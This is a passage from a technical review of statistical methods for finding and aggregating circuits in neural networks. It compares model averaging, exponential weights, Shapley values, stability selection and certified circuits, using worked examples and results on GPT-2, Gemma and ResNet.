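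Practical constraints sometimes force people to use a single model. Barbieri and Berger show that the expected squared error of a model is a constant plus the squared distance between its prediction and ȳ, the probability-weighted average of all the models' predictions. The best single model is therefore the one whose prediction is closest to the average, which may not be the most probable model. For example, if three models have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and predict 0, 10 and 11, the average is 6.3. The best single model is the one that predicts 10, although the one that predicts 0 is the most probable.

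The inclusion probability of a variable i is the total posterior probability of the models that contain it:

p(i) = the sum over all models M that contain i of P(M | y).

Barbieri and Berger define the median probability model as the set of all variables with p(i) of at least 1/2. They prove that, under certain priors, it is the best single model for prediction in linear regression with uncorrelated variables. It is also easier to find than the most probable model. Analysts usually explore the candidates with a Markov chain, a random walk that adds and drops variables and visits each model in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of visits to models containing variable i estimates p(i). With k variables, the analyst only has to check whether each of k shares is at least 1/2, instead of comparing how often the chain visits each of 2^k models.

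### Exponential weights

The Bayesian formula needs a probability model of the data. Exponential weighting needs only a loss. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, give candidate k the weight

w(k) = exp(−n · L(k) / T) / the sum over all candidates j of exp(−n · L(j) / T),

where L(k) is the candidate's average loss on n examples. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights favour the best candidates. At a low temperature nearly all the weight goes to the winner, and at a high one the weights are almost equal.

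Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that, for squared loss with all values between 0 and 1 and T = 4, the expected loss of the weighted average of M predictors exceeds that of the best single predictor by at most 4 · log(M) / (n + 1). Choosing only the best-scoring predictor does not achieve this rate in general. This bound holds on average over possible datasets, but on some datasets the weighted predictor does worse than the best achievable rate.

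The bound depends on the logarithm of M, so it can be small even when the number of candidates is huge. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small give 2^144 subsets, so log(M) is about 100, and 10,000 sentences would give a bound of 0.04. For the 32,000 edges, the same bound would take about 2.2 million sentences. In both cases, the theorem applies to the averaged output of all the candidates, and nobody can run even 2^144 circuits to compute it.

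### Spike-and-slab priors

Bayesian analysts often express a preference for small models through the prior on each coefficient. A spike-and-slab prior mixes two distributions:

coefficient(i) ~ (1 − π) · spike at zero + π · wide distribution around zero.

The spike represents variables that have no effect, and the slab, a wide distribution, represents those that do. Some versions put the spike exactly at zero, and others use a narrow bell curve around zero.

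If a model includes each of n variables independently with probability π, a model with k variables has prior probability π^k · (1 − π)^(n − k). Each additional variable therefore multiplies the prior by π / (1 − π). At π = 0.12 this factor is about 0.136, close to exp(−2). A penalty of 2 per component in an exponential weight is equivalent to a prior belief that each component has about a 12% chance of belonging to the circuit.

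Han and colleagues placed a spike-and-slab prior on every possible edge among 521 genes. This gave about 271,000 possible edges, more than eight times as many as GPT-2 small has. Their data came from experiments that disturbed each gene and recorded how the others responded. To make the problem tractable, they assumed linear effects and condensed the data into a table of each gene's total effect on every other gene. They then estimated an inclusion probability for each edge, and these probabilities helped predict which edges would reappear in held-out data and in a separate experiment.

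### From variables to masks

To apply this to circuits, replace the subset of variables with a mask. The fit of a mask is the loss of the network when everything outside the mask is ablated, and the prior favours small masks. The weight of a mask is then proportional to

exp(−a · loss − b · size),

where a plays the part of n / T and b is the penalty per component.

A variation on the earlier A, B and C example shows what the weights reveal. The behaviour needs C, which a circuit can now leave out, and it needs either A or B. Having both A and B is very slightly better than having one. With a = 50 (for instance 200 sentences at T = 4) and b = 2, the eight masks get these weights:

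| Mask | Loss | 50 × loss + 2 × size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | 0.02 | 5 | 0.42 |
| {B, C} | 0.02 | 5 | 0.42 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 6 | 0.16 |
| empty | 0.5 | 25 | about 0 |
| {A}, {B} or {C} | 0.5 | 27 | about 0 each |
| {A, B} | 0.5 | 29 | about 0 |

C has an inclusion probability of 1.00 because every mask with appreciable weight contains it. A and B each have an inclusion probability of 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58.

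Ablating one component at a time could misleadingly suggest that A and B are unimportant. Removing either one from the full set raises the loss only from 0 to 0.02, but removing both raises it to 0.5, as much as removing C does. Keeping only the parts that all three good masks share doesn't work either, because it leaves C alone, with a loss of 0.5.

The inclusion probabilities avoid the first mistake but don't show how A and B are related. A reader who took the two values of 0.58 as independent would calculate the chance that a good circuit contains neither A nor B as 0.42 × 0.42, or about 18%. The actual chance is practically zero. The analyst can show this by also reporting the joint probabilities, which are 1.00 for "A or B" and only 0.16 for "A and B".

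Here the median probability model is {A, B, C}, which works perfectly although it has the lowest weight of the three good masks. The median rule fails when a fourth component, D, can also replace A. Suppose C with any one of A, B and D has a loss of 0.02, and C with two or more of them has a loss of 0. The inclusion probabilities of A, B and D then fall to 0.43 each, so the median rule drops all three and returns C alone.

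Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, proved the corresponding result for regression with several identical copies of one variable. The best predictive model includes at least one copy when the probability that at least one is present exceeds one half. The median rule looks at each copy separately, so it wrongly leaves out every copy when that probability is above one half but each copy's own probability is below it. For correlated variables in general, they found that the median model loses only a little accuracy, and less than the most probable model does. The same mistake can do far more damage in a circuit, because leaving out every interchangeable head may destroy the behaviour.

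Fokoué proposed a different cutoff in 2008, and *Neural Feature Governance* (Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué, 2026) extends it to neurons. The analyst finds the most probable number of components, k, and keeps the k components with the highest inclusion probabilities. In the four-component example, masks of size 2 have 72% of the weight, so the rule keeps C and one of the three tied components, and this pair works. The rule can still fail when a circuit needs one component from each of two interchangeable pairs, because the two components with the highest probabilities may belong to the same pair.

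Ekwe and colleagues used their method to compress small feedforward networks. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, it kept as few as 8% of the original neurons. They trained the weights under a spike-and-slab prior, so their result is a new, smaller network. Circuit researchers have to leave the weights unchanged because they want to explain the existing network.

The weights also depend on a, the factor that multiplies the loss. In the three-component example, raising a from 50 to 500 gives {A, B, C} 99.9% of the weight, which amounts to selecting that one circuit. Lowering it to 5 gives the empty mask 54%, because the size penalty then outweighs the difference between a circuit that works and one that doesn't.

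### Sampling masks or learning a distribution

An analyst can list every mask for three components, but a real network has too many masks to list. A Markov chain could instead add or remove one component at each step and accept or reject the change based on the ratio of the new mask's weight to the old one's. In the example, it would move from {A, C} to {B, C} by adding B and then removing A. A chain of 100,000 steps, each tested on 100 sentences, takes 10 million passes through the network, more than it takes to score every edge exactly on the same number of sentences. The chain would try each of the 32,000 edges only about three times.

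A chain that changes one component at a time can also get stuck at one working circuit. In the exclusive-or network of Hadad and colleagues, adding or removing any single component of a working circuit makes the output wrong. The chain would have to pass through failing masks to reach another working circuit, and it would almost never accept the first step.

Instead of sampling, one can train a distribution q over masks by gradient descent, an approach known as variational inference. For the weights above, training would minimise

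the average under q of (a · loss + b · size) − the entropy of q.

Entropy measures how widely q spreads its probability. If q can take any form, the minimum is exactly the exponential weights. Without the entropy term, the minimum puts all the probability on the single best mask.

The mask method DiscoGP keeps each edge with probability σ(l). This looks like an inclusion probability, but the objective has no entropy term, so training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. A value of 0.58 would suggest a tie, or training that had not converged, not that 58% of the good circuits contain the edge.

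Bian and colleagues' method is closer to a Bayesian one. It limits the flow of information with the term β · KL(q, p), where q is a learned distribution they call the circuit's posterior, p is a Gaussian prior, and β sets the term's strength. However, the randomness is noise in the activations, so the learned value λ is the strength of a component's signal, not the probability that the component belongs to the circuit. They also report only one circuit.

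Adding an entropy term would not fully solve the problem if each component were still chosen independently. In the three-component example, the best independent approximation always keeps B and C and keeps A with probability 0.27, or the same with A and B swapped. It always includes one of two equally good components because independent choices that treated A and B alike would sometimes drop both. Representing "A or B" requires a distribution in which the components depend on each other.

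### Shapley values

Shapley values also average over subsets, but people use them to share out credit. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where players earn a reward together and each should get a fair part of it. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, give the formula for player i among n players:

φ(i) = the sum over all subsets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S with i) − v(S)),

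where v(S) is the reward that the players in S earn by themselves and |S| is their number. The factor in square brackets makes this equal to a simpler procedure: let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and average what player i adds on arrival.

In the three-component example, let v be the reduction in loss from 0.5. A adds 0.48 in the order C, A, B, because C is already there and B is not. It adds 0.02 in the two orders where B and C both come before it, and nothing in the remaining three. Its average over the six orders is 0.087. B also gets 0.087 and C gets 0.327, and the three values add up to the full improvement of 0.5.

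The inclusion probabilities of 0.58, 0.58 and 1.00, unlike Shapley values, measure how much of the good candidates' weight belongs to subsets that include each component. Failing subsets have almost no influence on them, while Shapley values count what a component adds to failing subsets as well as to good ones. Shapley values also don't favour small circuits, and they don't distinguish components that can replace each other from components that are needed together. With two components and a total reward of 1, each gets 0.5 whether either is enough alone or the behaviour needs both. Inclusion probabilities would separate these cases, since both components would score 1.00 if the behaviour needs both.

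*Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) applied Shapley values to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model fine-tuned on English. The reward was accuracy on 512 examples, minus the accuracy with every head removed. Exact values would take 2^144 evaluations, so Held and Yang sampled random orders for removing the heads, and stopped sampling a head once they were confident that it did no harm. They also ignored the part of each order in which fewer than half the heads remained. The estimates therefore reflect a mostly intact network, where a head will tend to look unimportant if other heads can replace it.

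Held and Yang then removed the heads whose values were reliably negative. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing nine heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 73.5% to 77.2%. On labelling parts of speech in Chinese, removing 18 heads raised it from 50.2% to 62.6%, although removing 18 heads at random also raised it, to 55.3%. One head improved performance in Swahili but reduced it in the other 14 languages. Shapley values are useful here because their sign helps identify heads that interfere with the task, which Held and Yang wanted to find.

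Saurez and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by dividing the credit within a single attention head. A head's query and key determine where it attends, and its value determines what it passes on. Treating these three as the players leaves only eight combinations to test, so they could compute the Shapley values exactly. On the indirect object task, the heads that write the answer depended mostly on their queries, and a group of heads that direct them depended mostly on their keys.

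### A distribution over circuits as the output

Méloux and colleagues propose a posterior distribution over graphs. They reason that importance scores vary, so a method that starts from a distribution of scores could also produce a distribution of circuits. As a first approximation, they suggest using the circuits from their bootstrap experiments, in which they resampled the dataset 100 times and repeated the whole discovery procedure each time. They leave a formal version, which would use Bayesian methods to learn graph structure, to future work.

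*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, also lists Bayesian structure learning among techniques that researchers could adapt to circuit discovery. No published study appears to have computed a full Bayesian average over the circuits of a transformer. *CIRCUS* takes a similar approach, scoring each edge by how often it appears across different analysis settings and comparing these scores to inclusion probabilities.

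Such frequencies can differ greatly from the weights in the formula. Suppose ACDC is run on the three-component example and always tests A before B. With a suitable threshold, every run then drops A and returns {B, C}. Over 100 bootstrap samples, B would have an inclusion frequency of 1 and A of 0, although the two are interchangeable. The bootstrap shows how much a procedure's output depends on the data, but it gives no weight to a candidate that the procedure never returns. A posterior would give {A, C} its share of the weight regardless of the search order.

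### Objections and replies

One complaint about averaging is that it produces something nobody can run. Averaging the three good masks gives A and B a strength of 0.58 each and C a strength of 1, which doesn't match any circuit the analyst tested. The average can also be harder to understand than its parts. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) gives an example with two explanations that each mention a single feature. Their average mentions both features equally, so by the paper's measure it has the highest possible complexity, while each original has the lowest. The paper's remedy is to look for a combined explanation that stays close to the average without being more complex than the originals.

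Another approach, from Bayesian causal inference, is to average predictions instead of graphs. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that computes what each candidate graph implies about an intervention, then averages the answers, weighted by the graphs' posterior probabilities. An experiment can check the averaged prediction, even though no single graph produced it.

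Weighted averaging works only in part for the three-component example. All three good circuits imply that removing C raises the loss by 0.48 or 0.50, and their weighted average is 0.48, close to the 0.50 rise in the full network. For removing A, {A, C} implies a rise of 0.48, {B, C} no rise, and {A, B, C} a rise of 0.02. The weighted average is 0.21, about ten times the true effect of 0.02. With genes, averaging hedges between graphs that are competing hypotheses about one unknown system, but {A, C} and {B, C} should not be treated as competing hypotheses because the network contains both routes at once.

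A simpler reply is that the analyst can publish the distribution as a ranked list of circuits, each of which anyone can run. In the example, two circuits hold 84% of the weight, but in a real network the list may be too long to be useful, since even the tiny sub-network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had thousands of valid circuits.

Another objection concerns when the averaging happens. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to measure the importance of input variables when several trained models disagree. One is to measure a variable's importance in each model and average the results. The other is to average the models' predictions and measure importance once, in the combined model. Averaging the importances evens out random variation but keeps the bias that comes from each model's prediction errors. Averaging the predictions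 first reduces those errors.

They worked out the difference for LOCO, a measure that compares a model's error with the error of a model trained without the variable. Apart from sampling noise, and for squared loss, the error in the combined model's importance equals the error of the averaged importances multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ) / B,

where B is the number of models and ρ the correlation between their outputs. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. They also tested the approach on data from 46,382 people, predicting body mass index from proteins in the blood. Ten models combined explained 62% of the variation, compared with 54% for a single model on average. The combined model gave clearer estimates for two proteins with known links to insulin, while the error bars of the averaged importances largely overlapped with zero.

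The finding applies less directly to circuits. Paillard and colleagues had several imperfect models of an unknown relationship, whereas circuit researchers have the network itself and can run it exactly. Activation patching also compares a network with itself, before and after a disturbance. Paillard and colleagues analysed two importance measures that make this kind of comparison and found that the order of averaging matters much less for them, because the model's errors largely cancel.

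In circuit discovery, the order does matter if a threshold is applied to the scores before they are averaged. Suppose an edge scores 0.49, 0.49 and 0.90 in three runs and the threshold is 0.50. The average score is 0.63, so averaging first keeps the edge. Applying the threshold in each run first gives one vote for the edge and two against, so a majority vote would drop it, because the votes don't reflect how far each score was from the threshold.

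## Keeping only what repeated runs agree on

Voting loses that information, but it needs only the circuits that the runs return, so it works with any discovery method. It also produces one circuit that anyone can run. To take a vote, the analyst repeats the discovery procedure many times, changing the data or the settings, and calculates each edge's inclusion frequency, the share of runs that selected it. The edges whose frequency passes a set threshold form the consensus circuit. An edge that 85 of 100 runs select is in the consensus at a threshold of 0.8 and out of it at 0.9.

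### Stability selection

The idea comes from statistics. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed it for problems with many more variables than observations, where the lasso and similar methods often choose different variables after a small change in the data. Their procedure wraps around any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the data, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record which variables it selects.
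3. Repeat this about 100 times and calculate each variable's inclusion frequency.
4. Keep the variables whose frequency is at least t.

The rule resembles Barbieri and Berger's median probability model but uses frequencies instead of posterior probabilities. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results.

They tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how much vitamin B2 it produced. They first shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that those genes could no longer predict anything. The lasso, tuned as usual by cross-validation, still selected 14 shuffled genes. With inclusion frequencies, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. When they also randomly varied the lasso's penalty on each gene, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

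They also proved a limit on the number of mistakes. If q is the average number of variables selected per run, p the number of candidates and t a threshold above 0.5, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2t − 1) · p).

With p = 1,000, q = 20 and t = 0.9, the bound is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, which means an average of at most one false selection in every two analyses.

Shah and Samworth's proof in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the analyst draws the halves in pairs, and the two halves in each pair share no data. A variable that appears in at least 90% of the halves must appear in both members of at least 80% of the pairs, which is the 2t − 1 in the formula. An irrelevant variable has at most a 20 in 1,000 chance of selection on one half, or 2%, and so at most a 0.04% chance of selection on both. The probability that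 it is selected on both halves in at least 80% of the pairs can't exceed 0.04% / 0.8, or 0.05%. With at most 1,000 irrelevant variables, the expected number that appear in at least 90% of the halves is at most 0.5.

The 2% figure depends on two conditions. The selection method must do no worse than random guessing, and the irrelevant variables must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of selections, so none is more likely to be selected than another. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish and that real data may violate it, although the bound held well in their numerical examples.

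For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and t = 0.9, the bound would be one false edge for a method that selects 161 edges per run, and 38 for a method that selects 1,000. But exchangeability is hard to defend here. Edges that leave the same head carry the same output, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and an unimportant edge is more likely to pass a threshold if it leaves a head with large outputs. It is also unclear what would count as a false edge. In regression, a false selection is a variable whose true coefficient is zero, but almost every edge has some effect on the network's output.

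Shah and Samworth avoid both problems by dropping exchangeability and instead bounding the number of variables that are kept even though the selection method rarely picks them. If a method selects 50 of 1,000 variables per run, then at a threshold of 0.6, stability selection keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single run on half the data would. The bound holds for any selection method and any number of pairs. It doesn't show which variables matter, and Shah and Samworth argue that even a precise definition of "signal" and "noise" doesn't help in understanding the procedure.

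### How often edges recur

Repeated runs of circuit discovery often select different edges. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times under each of several conditions on a copying task, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Between 27% and 79% of the edges appeared in only one or two of the three runs. They attribute this to redundancy in the network, where information can take several routes and small differences in the data determine which one ACDC keeps. They recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, in this case at least two of the three.

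A two-out-of-three vote is a coarse filter, because an edge that ACDC selects in 30% of runs still has a 22% chance of passing.

A high threshold can leave very few edges. Méloux and colleagues compared 330 circuits from GPT-2 small and found that 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of them, but only 7 appeared in more than 80%. A consensus circuit at that threshold would be about a tenth the size of the 68-edge greater-than circuit that ACDC found. A set of edges chosen this way may not connect the input to the output. No single run returned this set, so the analyst has to test its faithfulness separately.

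Reporting how often each edge appears across runs avoids some of this loss. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of transformers that process images, classifies edges as stable (in more than 90% of runs), borderline (50–90%) or unstable (under 50%). It also found that the edges present in every run differ between image classes.

### Varying the settings instead of the data

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh keeps the data fixed and varies the analyst's choices. The method starts from an attribution graph, which describes how a model arrived at one predicted token on one prompt. Most nodes are learned features, and each edge's weight measures the direct effect of one node on another. Analysts prune these graphs with two thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. A node threshold of 0.8, for example, keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence.

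CIRCUS prunes the same attribution graph under several settings, each a pair of thresholds. Core edges survive every setting and form the consensus circuit. Contingent edges survive at least half of the settings but not all, and noise edges survive fewer than half. The method calculates the graph only once, so the extra settings add 5.5% to the running time.

The settings have to prune the graph in different ways. Parekh first tried node and edge thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95, then 0.8 and 0.98, then 0.9 and 0.99. Each setting keeps everything the one before it kept, so the edges that survive all three are the same as those that survive the first, which is the strictest. Parekh therefore combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse, such as 0.6 with 0.99 and 0.9 with 0.95. With nine settings of this kind, the consensus matched a single setting on only 8 of 50 prompts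 in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

Parekh found that the consensus retained an average of 81% of the graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Parekh then compared it with the same number of edges, picked by influence from all those that survived at least one setting. The consensus retained more weight on 47 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of the 20 Llama prompts. It also retained more weight than a random selection from the same pool on all 20 Llama prompts, but on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. A later version of *CIRCUS* reports that the consensus is 28 times smaller than the full set of surviving edges, and that the advantage also holds on 50 reasoning tasks.

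Edge weights in the attribution graph don't show what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Parekh therefore took activations from a prompt with a different answer, patched them into the consensus nodes, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4. Patching every node that survived any setting gave 34.2, so the consensus nodes reached 57% of this ceiling. Patching the same number of random nodes reached 20%, and patching nodes chosen to match the consensus nodes in influence reached 5%, which suggests that influence in the graph predicts causal effect poorly.

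The best single setting for each prompt produced a better circuit than the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. However, an analyst can identify that setting only by comparing the results afterwards, and the consensus came within two percentage points of the best setting's retained weight. Voting mainly protects against an unlucky choice of thresholds.

CIRCUS gives no guarantee about errors. The settings are a fixed list that Parekh chose, so the assumptions behind the bound of Meinshausen and Bühlmann don't hold. An inclusion frequency of 1 means only that an edge survived all of those settings. Since the method doesn't vary the data, the frequency can't show whether the edge would matter on another prompt. Because every setting prunes by influence, more influential edges survive more settings almost by construction. In an analysis with three settings,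 inclusion frequency had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablating the edge.

### A guarantee against changes in the data

A guarantee is possible if the analyst randomises the data in a controlled way. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat discovery 1,000 times, deleting each example with a fixed probability d before every run. They then make one of three decisions about each component:

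- If the probability that a run selects it is above a threshold τ, they certify it as in the circuit.
- If the probability that a run leaves it out is above τ, they certify it as out.
- Otherwise they abstain, and leave it out of the reported circuit.

They estimate these probabilities from the 1,000 runs, with a statistical correction for testing thousands of components at once.

The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose someone replaces one image. In every run that happens to delete this image, discovery sees exactly what it would have seen before the replacement. With d = 0.6, that covers 60% of runs, so the edit can change the result in at most 40% of them. If more than 95% of runs selected a neuron before the edit, more than 55% must still select it afterwards, which is a majority. A second edit could affect up to 64% of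 runs (1 − 0.6²), and the majority would no longer be safe. In general, the number of edits that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(d), rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, this gives r = 1. Anani and colleagues prove that each certified component keeps its majority within r edits. This is weaker than their claim that the certified decisions themselves can't change. An edit could lower a neuron's frequency from 0.96 to 0.56, and someone who repeated the whole procedure would then abstain on it.

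They tested the method on ResNet-101, an image recognition network, with 50 images for each of 100 classes from the ImageNet collection. The base method ranks neurons by relevance and keeps the top share in each layer. To measure accuracy, they set all other neurons to zero and counted how often the circuit for a class recognised images of that class. They used the ImageNet circuits unchanged on the shifted data and reported each method at its best size:

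| Images | Full network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On a fourth shifted set, ImageNet-O, accuracy rose from 93% to 98%. The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet, they contained 34% of the neurons, compared with 70% for the uncertified ones. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons that the method abstained on responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear alongside watches.

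These accuracies don't show that the circuits are faithful. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that recognises 94% of a set of images when the network recognises 7% is not reproducing the network's behaviour. Removing neurons that favour other classes could account for much of the improvement.

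Anani and colleagues also compared their rule with a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs. The vote improved on the base method, but the certified circuits did better still on all five image sets. The higher threshold seems to improve circuits beyond what averaging achieves. On a vision transformer, however, the best certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

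The GPT-2 small experiments used EAP-IG as the base method, with 100 prompts per task. Certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, but the certified circuits used 13% of the graph's edges instead of 30% for the indirect object task, and 1% instead of 4% for greater-than. On a harder version of the indirect object task, with long distractions inserted into the prompts, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for uncertified circuits and 79% for the full network.

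The guarantees for language cover 8 to 59 edits, but they depend on deleting 95% or 99% of the prompts. At 99%, a run uses one prompt on average, and about 37% of the random subsets contain none. The components that survive this are those the method finds from almost any single prompt. For images, the same deletion rate worked badly with 50 examples per class and well with 1,000.

Anani and colleagues store the scores for each image and recombine them for every random subset, so 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one. ACDC and learned masks don't produce separate scores for each example, so each run would require a whole new search.

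### Filtering and combining scores

Two entries to the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition applied agreement earlier in the process, to the edges' scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that some edges' scores change sign between samples of data, so the same edge seems to help the right answer in one sample and hurt it in another. Over ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

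They drew ten bootstrap samples, scored every edge on each with EAP-IG, and calculated the interval

mean score ± 1.96 · standard deviation / √10.

An edge stays only if its whole interval lies on one side of a cutoff. This test is more lenient than it looks, because dividing the spread of bootstrap scores by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. The spread already estimates the uncertainty of an edge's score without that division. More bootstrap samples would narrow the interval further and let more of the unstable edges pass.

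The table shows how the filter alone changes the benchmark's two measures on validation data. These are the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better) and the distance from exact agreement (lower is better).

| Task and model | Area, before → after | Distance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 2.93 → 3.19 | 0.041 → 0.097 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 → 2.62 | 0.025 → 0.285 |
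| Indirect object, Gemma-2 | 5.44 → 5.61 | 0.056 → 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 → 1.25 | 0.140 → 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.82 → 1.91 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.92 → 1.98 | 0.042 → 0.049 |

The filter increased the area in all six cases but made the distance worse in four, and much worse in Qwen-2.5. One likely reason is that the network uses many edges with small or variable effects, so a circuit without them can favour the right answer more strongly but match the network less well. Nikankin and colleagues left the filter out of their entry for distance. For area, they combined it with integer programming, which beat the baseline on the test data in four of the six cases. The largest gain was from 2.27 to 2.51, for the indirect object task in Qwen-2.5.

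Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, looked for agreement between methods by taking the mean, minimum or maximum of each edge's scores. The minimum acts like an intersection, because an edge needs a high score from every method, and the maximum acts like a union. The mean worked best, though it doesn't require agreement, since a very high score from one method can make up for a low score from another.

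They also used one method to start another, which produced the version of Edge Pruning in the winning ensemble. They converted EAP-IG's scores into initial mask values and then trained the mask for 1,000 steps. On the competition's private test data, the areas under the faithfulness curve were:

| Task and model | EAP-IG | Mean of three EAP variants | EAP-IG, then Edge Pruning | Mean of all four |
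|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 1.89 | 2.11 | 2.37 | 2.43 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

Averaging three similar methods lowered the score on multiple-choice questions by almost a third. Adding the mask trained by Edge Pruning removed that drop, perhaps because its errors differ from those of the EAP variants. On the distance measure, the full ensemble and EAP-IG both averaged 0.03.

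### Agreeing on a mistake

Repeating a method can't correct an error that it makes every time. In the example where component C needs only one of the signals from A and B, EAP gives both edges a score of zero on every sentence, so both would have an inclusion frequency of 0 however the sentences were resampled. The procedure of Anani and colleagues could then certify both edges as out of the circuit. The certificate would be valid because no small edit to the data would change the decision, but removing both edges would destroy the behaviour.

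The same limit applies to misleading patterns in the data. Random deletion can expose a neuron that responds to wrists if only some of the watch photographs show a wrist. If nearly all of them did, wrists would also be common in almost every random subset, and the neuron would probably be kept.

Agreement between different methods is somewhat better evidence, since the methods may fail in different ways. The three EAP variants all use gradients to approximate the same patching experiment, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and a method that ablates components directly.

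### Interchangeable parts split the vote

Like the median rule, strict agreement can discard every one of several interchangeable parts. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) studied regression problems where several variables are noisy copies of one important hidden quantity. They proved that, with two equally good copies, the lasso tends to select one of them, each with equal probability, and then select other variables. Each copy therefore has an inclusion frequency of about 1/2. With ten copies, it would be about 1/10.

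One simulation included 10 copies of a strong signal, 10 weaker variables with real effects, and 80 irrelevant variables. Many of the weaker variables had higher inclusion frequencies than the copies, although any one copy would have been more useful than a weaker variable. Stability selection predicted worse than a single lasso run at most model sizes.

A circuit method that chooses between A and B at random would likewise select each in half of the runs, so any threshold above 0.5 would drop both, even though every run returned a working circuit. This doesn't always happen in practice. In Makou and colleagues' work, the core that circuits share across most conditions recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest.

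Faletto and Bien's remedy is to calculate how often the method selects at least one member of a group. If this frequency is high, they replace the group with a weighted average of its members. In the example, the group of A and B would have a frequency of 1. The averaging doesn't work for circuits, because an average of two attention heads is not a part of the network. An analyst could instead keep both heads, or report that the circuit needs at least one of them.

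Group counting requires the analyst to know which parts are interchangeable. In regression, a high correlation between variables is a good sign that they are. Correlation is less reliable in a network, because two heads with correlated activations may still do different jobs. The analyst can also compare the circuits from repeated runs. If two parts each appear in about half of 100 circuits but never in the same one, they are probably substitutes, which the analyst can check by ablating them separately and then together. The 464 edges that appeared in at least one of Méloux and colleagues' circuits form 107,416 pairs, so it helps to test only those that rarely appear together.

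## Reporting separate circuits for different inputs

Two parts may rarely appear in the same circuit because they are substitutes, or because the network uses one on some inputs and the other on the rest. Suppose a network uses head A on a third of the sentences and head B on the other two thirds. Patching either head lowers the logit difference by 3.6 on the sentences where the network uses it and has no effect on the others, so the average score is −1.2 for A and −2.4 for B. A selection rule will probably keep both heads. Model averaging will give both a high inclusion probability, because a circuit that lacks either one fails on many sentences. A consensus circuit will also include both, because almost every bootstrap sample contains both kinds of sentence. Readers could easily conclude from any of these results that A and B work together, although the network never uses both on the same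 sentence.

The remaining approach is to group the inputs before averaging and report a circuit for each group. "Indirect object identification" is a category researchers made up, and the network may handle different examples of it in different ways. Rai and colleagues call the usual workflow hypothesis-driven because researchers who use it assume that one mechanism handles the whole task.

### When one circuit hides two mechanisms

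Rai and colleagues examined what happens when the assumption is false by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts at a time and kept the top 5% of edges. On new prompts, the circuits had these faithfulness scores:

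| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

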